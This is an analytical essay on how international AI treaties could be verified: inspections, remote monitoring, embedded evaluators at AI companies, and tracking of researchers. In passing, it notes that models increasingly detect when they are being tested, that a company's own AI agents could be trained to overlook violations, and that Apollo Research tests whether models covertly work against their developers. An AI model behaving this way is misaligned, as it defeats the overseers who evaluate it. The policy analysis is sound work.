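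International bodies are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the database, but only 21 of its 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when one state accuses another. That is plausible, but the database records what treaties allow, not how well inspections worked. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. Under an AI treaty, the suspected violator might well be a great power itself.

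Two draft AI treaties, both from people connected with MIRI, differ on who should carry out inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the agency's 15-member council, and the other members would fill the remaining ten by election. The later MIRI draft keeps a technical body to set standards and coordinate the work, but leaves most of the checking to the United States and China.

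| | The book's draft | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The agency's own staff | Mainly the member states, with the United States and China in the lead |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of the 15-member council | Every member of a council that starts with the United States and China |
| A training run in the monitored band | May go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
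| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it private unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with both governments |
| Who pays | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's | The members of the Executive Council |

Both drafts allow 24 hours for access and up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year. Scher and colleagues give several reasons for leaving verification to states. They expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions from their own evidence. Both already have intelligence services, and no treaty has given an international body comparable intelligence capabilities. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes. The INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons likewise left verification to the parties.

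This choice has some historical support. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the two superpowers checked each other's missiles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a partial counterexample, since the United States and Russia have admitted its inspectors.

The arrangement looks worse to other countries, which would have to admit American and Chinese officials while having no vote on the council that sends them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that hundreds of mutual inspections would be too hard to coordinate, and that states would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They want a new inspectorate modelled on the chemical weapons organisation. Taiwan strengthens their case, because its chip factories would need inspecting and it is unlikely to welcome inspectors from Beijing. It already accepts IAEA inspections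 of its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

A treaty could divide the work, with the United States and China inspecting each other and an international body inspecting everyone else. Chennery and colleagues similarly recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI companies, then building towards an international inspectorate. The United States and China would still have to agree on who inspects their chips in other countries.

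### Inspection as espionage

Inspectors are foreigners with a legal right to enter buildings that the host state would rather keep closed. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, how much intrusion a state will accept depends on how tense its relations with the other side are, how worried it is about advanced AI, and which risks worry it most.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see without turning them away. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random and enter only those. If it withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way, because otherwise it could use managed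 access to hide a violation.

Covering sensitive items should work well in a data centre, because nobody can learn a model's weights by looking at a chip. The host can switch off screens, hide the labels on cables and let inspectors count servers from the aisle. The inspectors would still learn something about the cluster's size and layout, but the host would already have declared much of this.

A substitute for access is harder to find. Suppose the host refuses to open a military computer room. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so sixteen of them need roughly 11 kilowatts. If a meter on the room's only power supply never shows more than that, the room can't be running a cluster above the MIRI draft's size limit at full speed. But if the room holds several hundred ordinary servers, they would use far more power, and the meter reading couldn't show whether such a cluster was there. The host could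 instead let the inspectors open ten of the room's fifty cabinets, chosen at random. If five cabinets contained forbidden chips, the inspectors would have about a 69% chance of opening at least one.

The MIRI draft's rule on sensitive sites follows the same approach. The technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how much it matters to national security. Sensitive sites would have more automated checks, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security when foreigners did enter. Without such a rule, military and intelligence agencies might refuse any monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that someone must still verify these sites, and admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. The rule would also give a government planning a forbidden project a reason to put it in a building that it could call a military secret.

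Managed access gives less protection when inspectors have to read code and training data before approving a run. The MIRI draft doesn't allow them to take copies away, but the technical body may request copies of the model, both during training and once it is finished. One article requires that body to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Under another, no state gets access to a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide whether the model itself counts as relevant information, and how much of the code and data the two governments could see.

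Confidentiality rules offer limited protection. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but an American inspector who tells Washington what a Chinese company is training may be doing what the job requires. An international inspectorate can better protect confidential information, at least if its staff don't also report to their governments.

### Too many sites for inspectors to visit

Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Their facility count appears to be broader than the 700 declared facilities mentioned earlier, but on either figure the agency visits the average site only a few times a year. At 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would reach each of the world's estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts once every three to ten years. The MIRI draft would gather the AI chips into fewer buildings,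 but inspectors could still spend only a small part of the year at most of them.

The IAEA supplements its inspections with remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. In the Uppsala data, international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make remote monitoring the main means of verifying an AI treaty, drawing on power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would also make visits when the data looked odd or a state asked.

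They also propose that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Neither a powerful protector nor the MIRI draft's consensus rule could then block the inspection. But false alarms could overwhelm the system. If a country had 300 monitored sites and each produced one false alarm a year, the total would be fifteen times the number of challenge inspections the MIRI draft allows. The treaty would need a less burdensome first step. The MIRI draft's procedure for disputes might serve, since it gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain.

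Remote monitoring also works less well for hidden sites. One model for Andersson Sundén and colleagues is the 337-facility network that monitors for nuclear tests. A large underground explosion sends shock waves across borders, so a sensor in one country can detect a test in another. A small data centre produces no comparable signal, so a treaty would still depend on chip counts, satellites, informants and the right to inspect such sites in person.

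Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, even at declared sites. Until better equipment exists, they say, owners would probably have to host inspectors on site continuously or switch off their chips. The treaty would therefore need the most inspectors in its first years, before there has been much time to train them.

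## Checking what AI companies and researchers work on

Even if inspectors found every large cluster and checked every job on it, researchers could keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. The computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year on average, but some of that fall comes in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. On their figures, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s needs 117 days to reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. After another jump of that size, the cluster could train an equally capable model in 16 days. A steady fall would give the treaty organisation time to lower its limits, but a jump might come with little warning. Methods outside deep learning, the approach behind nearly all current AI, might need far fewer chips still.

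The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason, but much of that research needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could own 16 undeclared H100s and use up to 10²² FLOP in a training run without approval, so that half would have fallen within its limits. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, eight H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in a day and a half.

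The other half needed more chips. Practitioners also report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so finding out which ideas hold up takes a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips holds back frontier research. Scher doesn't specify which research a treaty should ban and considers only how a verifier could detect it. Most of the methods involve monitoring people, code and records.

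### Whole-lab inspection

The simplest way to learn what an AI company is working on is to send in inspectors. Choussat and Khoja propose this in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) and call it whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's frontier AI companies. They could also read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security, but couldn't start or stop anything.

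Suppose the treaty forbids AI systems from doing AI research on their own. Inspectors would start with the largest computing jobs and check whether they are research into making models more capable. They could limit how long an AI agent may work without a person, track how much computing the company uses to run its models internally, and confirm that only people start training runs or approve releases. They could question staff at their desks. AI systems would do much of the reading and report possible violations to the inspectors.

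Inspectors could also check whether companies comply with limits on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. They would test the model before and after, and could block its release if it had improved too much. They could read the training data to see which skills the company was trying to improve. A treaty might allow training that makes a model harder to misuse, or better at a narrow medical task, while forbidding training that makes it a better programmer.

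Choussat and Khoja say that none of this needs a new invention, because AI companies already log their experiments and most already record employees' screens and keystrokes. They are right that access could begin quickly, long before engineers finish the sealed rooms and mutually trusted taps. It would also be hard for a company to cheat if its own government wanted it to comply.

Cheating would be harder to detect if a government helped the company. The government could leave the company's logs accurate and put the forbidden project in another building with other staff. Choussat and Khoja would look for it using chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, but a small site could go unnoticed in all three. They also suggest that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents to search its files, but this has the same problem as the operator-supplied tap, since the company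 could have trained those agents to overlook things.

The inspectors would also have to make difficult judgements. Choussat and Khoja point to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads by hand, but the question of what counts as "too much improvement" may not have a right answer as a warhead count does. Scher notes that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how much a given change in training will improve a model, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. He would treat a surprising test result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

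### Would inspectors learn more than spies already do?

Inspectors with this access would see nearly everything an AI company knows. Choussat and Khoja reply that a rival state can steal most of it anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, break into the network, or plant spyware in the hardware before it arrives.

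Scher partly supports this. He thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and that algorithmic secrets are hard to guard because they are often small pieces of knowledge. But a state that could steal something may not have stolen it yet. A spy gets some of the files, perhaps months late, and can't be sure they are complete or genuine. An inspector can search the whole record, including the failed experiments, which could show a rival what not to try, and can ask the people who ran them to explain the work.

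AI companies still act as though they have secrets to protect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American developer, wants both stronger protection against model theft and slower development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The leading country also has more to lose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Inspecting whole labs could give away much of that lead. This would matter little while both sides kept the treaty, because neither could use the other's methods to train a stronger model. But if the treaty collapsed, the country that had been behind would resume the race roughly level. The reply about theft is therefore more persuasive for an agreement that both sides expect to last than for a pause of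 a year or two. If the reply is right, spies could also already detect a good deal of cheating, so inspectors would be less necessary than Choussat and Khoja suggest.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei has proposed a milder way of putting outsiders inside AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would grant permanent access whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

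A whole-lab inspector would answer to a treaty partner, possibly a hostile one, and would check limits the company can't change, whereas an embedded evaluator comes at the company's invitation and checks the company's own promises. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate, later step and concedes that it would be much harder.

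By December both companies had made arrangements with outside evaluators, on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six researchers; may publish without approval, apart from narrow redactions |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays for the work |
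| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
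| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original proposal. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. In an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, including one on automated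 research.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can read only a small part of what a frontier company produces, and adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Whole-lab inspectors would have the same trouble, and would often have to work in a foreign language with staff who had less reason to help them.

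Accenture's independence is more doubtful, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which several evaluators said that evaluators should have no other major business with the company they review. UA.News reports that only METR has so far had the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, so Accenture's access was presumably lower or had not yet begun.

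OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the staff chat system, OpenAI limits who they may talk to, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Under that rule, a treaty inspector who received a truthful tip about a secret project but couldn't establish it independently could report it only if the suspect confirmed it.

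In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and disputes Balesni's account that colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a treaty that relied on employees talking to inspectors would have to protect them from being dismissed for it.

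China has no equivalent. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be present while a company develops a model. Amodei's essay also calls for keeping advanced chips from China, and Zhao expects this to affect how Beijing judges the rest of the essay. For now, the embedded teams can show how much outsiders can learn inside a cooperative company, but they give neither government any assurance about the other.

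### Twenty-eight ways to check research

A treaty that restricts research has to cover more than the well-known companies. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established developer that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue the research because they believe in it. He lists 28 mechanisms, which the table regroups by what they observe or control. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense but would make compliance more likely.

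| What they observe or control | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People (9) | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; signed statements from employees; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; education of researchers; public orders from leaders to comply |
| Workplaces and records (8) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secured offices; record-keeping; search warrants; registration of research plans; review before publication |
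| Work on declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of what users ask models to do; detection of forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| Models, algorithms and data (4) | Tests for unexplained improvement; preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; securing existing algorithms and data |
| Chip development (2) | Monitoring of chip-design software; monitoring of chip factories |

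Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower programme would be straightforward to set up. It would need a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and preferably a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Breaking an AI treaty might not lead to a fine, so governments would have to fund the rewards. Someone reporting their own government would also need a way out of the country, and Scher suggests offering them and their family asylum.

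Large secret projects should leak more easily than small ones. If each member of a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure within that year is 87% with 100 staff and 18% with 10. A state can reduce the risk by choosing loyal people and watching them. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, had tens of thousands of staff and dozens of facilities, and it ran for two decades after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. That treaty had no verification system, but the case shows that a large staff doesn't guarantee an early leak.

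In **interviews**, inspectors would ask researchers whether they, or anyone they knew of, had done restricted work since the ban. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but if the home country is running the secret project, the researcher would have to answer in front of one of its officials. Lie detectors won't solve this, because scientists haven't established that they work for screening, even though American intelligence agencies use them for it. Scher would treat a suspicious result only as a reason to ask more questions.

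**Search warrants** would let inspectors examine buildings, files and computers. Research is hard to do without notes, so it often leaves a trail of code, results and messages. A domestic judge might be too lenient in issuing warrants, and the host country would find it hard to accept a foreign one. As a compromise, Scher proposes an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The closest precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no state has yet requested.

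**Code review** is among the most promising tools for declared companies. An AI system would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only that a certain file seems to contain, say, a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. Researchers still need to find a way to prove to an outsider that the review covers all the code every time, and to make sure that nobody can trick the system. The system would also have to be accurate. If a company made 5,000 code changes a week and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to clear 50 false alarms a week.

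Reviewing training runs for new methods could catch research that began elsewhere. A team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would want a large cluster to build a powerful model with it, and large clusters are the ones a treaty is most likely to monitor. Inspectors would compare the training code with known methods and ask where anything new had come from. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods would make this comparison simpler. These reviews wouldn't stop a state that also had a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

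Scher writes that governments could readily set up whistleblower programmes, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees, while checks on how chips are used need the most development. The easy measures are not always strong. For example, five employees from different departments might sign a statement that their company does no restricted research, but Scher thinks a highly competent cheat would get around that. He is unsure how well the whole set of measures would work.

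### Following individual researchers

Both draft treaties provide for tracking individual researchers. Under *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, each country would set up an agency that knows which researchers work near the restricted areas, tells them the rules and punishes violations. The treaty organisation could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work on something close to it. It could also monitor where they work and where they are, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Its reports to the Executive Council would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. A note to the draft suggests that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

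The MIRI agreement uses interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, and Scher and colleagues say it aims for non-invasive methods. They also say that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of the plan, including the tracking of researchers.

Suppose Anna has spent four years designing training algorithms at an American frontier company. A treaty bans that work, and six months later she leaves for a start-up that builds software to read hospital scans. The start-up owns twelve H100s, which is below the MIRI draft's limit of 16, so it doesn't have to declare them.

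Anna is still subject to monitoring after she leaves, because the rules cover anyone who used to do restricted research. Before she goes, the auditors at her company check her recent code and logs. Inspectors then ask what she has worked on since the ban and whether anyone has approached her about secret work. In the book's draft, these inspectors work for the treaty organisation. In the MIRI draft, they might be American or Chinese, with the organisation's research division coordinating. The domestic agency records her new job and asks the start-up about its research. Medical software is probably allowed, although she will use many of the same skills.

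In the spring Anna finds a change to the training method that cuts its computing needs by two-thirds, and she suspects it would work on language models too. Article IX requires a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so she can tell the agency, which tries to contain the idea. The article doesn't cover whether the start-up may keep using the method for scans or whether reporting it protects her from punishment, so an honest researcher might well hesitate to report it.

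If she says nothing, chip monitoring won't reveal it. Developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer chips than her start-up owns. The verifier would have to hope that a colleague talks, that she admits it in a later interview, or that the method appears in a training run at a monitored site.

Suppose Anna resigns and flies abroad without telling anyone. The agency would want to find her, but she might have gone to look after a sick parent. An unexplained absence could justify another interview, but a search should require stronger evidence. Article IX doesn't specify how often or how precisely researchers must report where they are, or when the monitoring ends. Negotiators would have to settle these details before anyone could judge whether the rules were proportionate.

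The number of people to follow depends on whom the treaty covers. Scher's estimates range from a few thousand, if it covers only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it covers all software engineers. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. If 30,000 people were on the list and one in ten changed jobs each year, inspectors would conduct 3,000 interviews a year. With two inspectors spending two days on each interview, this would take about 55 full-time staff. A list of 10 million people would take about 18,000 staff under the same assumptions.

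### Objections, and the record of past limits

The monitoring would cover people whom nobody suspects of anything, and a government could use it against critics or against scientists who want to emigrate. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use those powers. The reply assumes that superintelligence is near and that the treaty would stop it. Even someone who accepts both could object that an authoritarian government would run its own domestic agency and might ignore the safeguards.

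American courts would be another obstacle. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he needed an arms dealer's registration and an export licence to publish his encryption program abroad. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. A federal appeals court ruled similarly in 2000, in a case brought by a law professor. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge.

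Restricted research is also hard to define. A faster training method might help a hospital as much as a superintelligence project, and much of the work on controlling AI requires understanding how to improve it. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. But he admits that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. A long list of banned topics would miss less than a short one, but it would put many ordinary computer scientists under monitoring.

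Nuclear secrecy had clearer boundaries. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Officials could recognise much of what they needed to protect, such as the critical mass of plutonium or the design of an implosion bomb. Prosecutions were rare, but they seem to have deterred others. Secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Building a bomb also took uranium or plutonium and large, conspicuous plants to produce it, whereas a new AI algorithm may need only a few chips.

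Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent and probably a closer one. The United States classed it as a munition in 1954. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key, and a practical system followed within two years. Banks and, later, internet businesses needed strong encryption. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program online, and campaigners printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export limits on consumer and open-source encryption. The rules failed to contain ideas that were easy to copy and that large industries wanted, and the same is true of AI algorithms. However, the cryptographers published openly and most of their work was legal. An international ban with prison sentences would have stronger effects than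 one country's export rules.

A ban might also push the most determined researchers into hiding, where nobody could check their safety precautions. When American biologists called for a pause on some genetic engineering in 1974, Soviet scientists carried on with similar experiments. Scher expects some people to continue under a treaty too, but thinks most would stop once the work was illegal, shameful and no longer backed by investors. He guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

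If progress fell in proportion to effort, then even with the 10% figure, a hundredfold drop in the computation needed for a given capability would take about 42 years instead of a little over four. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the people who carried on might be unusually able and could start with the most promising ideas. But a treaty could still gain decades without catching everyone, as long as none of the people it missed made an advance as large as the transformer.

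This estimate also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project could then manage with very few human experts, leaving hardly anyone to interview or to inform on it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but copies of a model are easy to make and hard to find. Scher describes one option, which is to stop anyone training a model that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of its training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research skill. Verifying the score would be the weak point, because no current test can show that a model is incapable of something.

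## Technical experts as treaty staff, and the cost to safety research

A treaty inspector can learn to check serial numbers against a register in a few weeks, but judging whether a company's training code contains a new algorithm takes someone who could have written the code. Apart from the people who build frontier models, the most likely candidates are safety researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they don't. There are probably fewer than a thousand of them. One purpose of slowing AI down is to give these researchers more time, so hiring many of them as inspectors would partly defeat that purpose.

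Hardly anyone seems to have written directly about this conflict. Some authors call on AI researchers to help with arms control, and others say a pause is worth little without progress in safety research. Weighing the two needs against each other takes a good deal of inference.

### What the jobs require

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would create several of these jobs. The treaty's technical body would review the code and data for training runs in the monitored band, agree beforehand on small changes the operator may make during a run, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Its staff would maintain the list of approved training methods, decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which must stop, and answer researchers who ask where a project falls. They would also test models to see whether the computing limits were still low enough, and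 lead the engineering of better monitoring equipment.

The table adds the people who would attack the equipment, inspect the sites and advise negotiators. Its last column is inference, because no published work seems to compare these jobs with safety researchers' skills.

| Job | Main skills | Do safety researchers have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing taps, gateways and verification facilities | Chip design, optics, networking, cryptography | Rarely |
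| Attacking that equipment | Hardware security, hacking, signal analysis | Rarely, except for attacks on AI auditors |
| Inspecting sites | Data-centre operations, record-keeping, languages | Rarely, but other people could learn quickly |
| Reading code, logs and training data | Experience of training large models | Often, though frontier developers have more |
| Certifying evaluations | Designing tests, and noticing when a model behaves differently because someone is testing it | Yes, this is a branch of safety research |
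| Revising thresholds and the list of restricted research | Knowledge of trends in algorithms and computing | Some do |
| Advising negotiators | Treaty law, diplomacy, and enough technical knowledge to judge a proposal | Some know the technology, but few know treaties |

Certifying evaluations is the hardest of these jobs to give to anyone else, because the methods are unfinished. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear inspection. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Any trained expert could check the reading against an agreed standard. AI has no comparable instrument. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, can't yet produce evidence that all AI experts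 would accept. Certifiers would therefore have to improve their methods while using them, so some of their work would be safety research, whoever paid for it.

Bucknall and colleagues go further and treat verification as an area of technical AI safety. On that definition, a safety researcher who moves to verification hasn't left the field. But designing an optical splitter does little to show whether a model has the goals its developers intended, and if a treaty is meant to give researchers time to answer that question, some of them still need to work on it.

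### A few dozen engineers

Around 40 independent researchers and people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits met for two days in Berkeley, California, at a workshop on verifying future AI agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, initiated the workshop. The participants mostly agreed on a first system to build, but the field was still tiny and lacked talent and funding.

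Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a similar figure in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He says "definitely less than 50" people work on the engineering side and is fairly sure he has dealt with nearly all of them, but he has no rigorous estimate of the whole field.

Amodo traces the field to a 2020 paper, published a month before the release of GPT-3, which called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. Six years later it is still those experts who are missing. After the Berkeley workshop, the field was looking for ten kinds of technical recruit:

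- engineers who program reconfigurable chips, work on data-centre networks or design analogue circuits
- specialists in silicon photonics, which handles light on a chip
- cryptographers, and researchers who prove mathematically that a program does what it should
- security specialists and independent hackers
- people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, where equipment has to process network data extremely quickly
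- engineers who build the systems that train and run AI models

Only the last group specialises in AI. The field also wanted salespeople, diplomats, arms-control veterans and people who know the Chinese AI industry. So the field mostly lacks people whom safety research doesn't employ. Fist says many thousands of people already work on problems such as whether an attacker can extract a secret key from a chip. The field would have to recruit some of them.

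China may have a worse shortage. The Berkeley participants thought mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and almost nobody working on verification for treaties. Chinese scholars have since helped write the Safe AI Forum's report on verification between the two countries. But if each side will trust only equipment that its own people have built or examined, American engineers can't make up for a shortage of Chinese ones.

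Several proposals from 2026 would put more money and people into the work. Amodo reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists verification technology and the government's technical capacity among its seven areas for action. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that industry would probably have to do most of the work, while government could fund basic research through bodies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency. He would also give chip companies a commercial reason to help by letting them export chips to more countries if the chips can report their location.

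Scher and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments recruit people for "AI monitoring, threat evaluation, and safety research". Grouping the three makes sense for an official planning a training programme, because all three kinds of work need some of the same people. But a government could then meet its recruitment target by filling the monitoring jobs and neglecting the research. Scher and colleagues also suggest looking for experts in neighbouring fields, which would reduce competition for the same people.

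### How many people a treaty might need

Nobody has agreed how many inspectors an AI data centre should have, so any total is only an illustration. Two precedents give a range, from the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant to the thirty at the Votkinsk missile factory. The table takes its number of sites from the rough range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centres above 10 megawatts, which seems to include sites with few AI chips or none. It also shows a case with fewer sites, in which states move all the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents into sites of 100,000 each.

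| Case | Sites | Staff at two per site | Staff at thirty per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in sites of 100,000 | 202 | 404 | 6,060 |
| Low estimate of sites above 10 MW | 335 | 670 | 10,050 |
| High estimate of sites above 10 MW | 1,325 | 2,650 | 39,750 |

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical AI safety, according to an estimate based on the staff of known organisations. In 2022, the figures were 300 and 100. If the technical field kept growing at the same rate, it would have had about 750 people in 2026.

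With two inspectors per site, the treaty would need from two-thirds to more than four times the number of people in the technical safety field in 2025. With resident teams of thirty per site, it would need 10 to 66 times that number. Even if every safety researcher volunteered, they would fill at most a tenth of those posts, so the treaty would have to recruit nearly all its inspectors elsewhere.

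The two precedents also differ in whether inspectors can be present around the clock. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave, so a team of thirty can cover six posts. A team of two is too small to staff even one post continuously and would have to rely on cameras and taps at night.

Visiting inspectors would add to the total. Fist says his group's modelling suggests that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's AI chips are where they should be, though sampling can't rule out a few missing ones. If each inspection took four people three days, including travel, the work would need about 545 full-time inspectors. That is nearly as many people as the technical safety field had in 2025, but to count chips, inspectors don't need to understand alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

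Far fewer posts need expertise in AI. Scher and colleagues consider eight developers in their estimate of the number of frontier researchers. Placing six evaluators in each, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would take 48 people, and placing thirty in each would take 240. If operators also propose 1,000 training runs a year in the monitored band, which is a guess, and one American and one Chinese specialist each spend a week reviewing every run, the reviews would take about 45 more people. The total would then be between 93 and 285.

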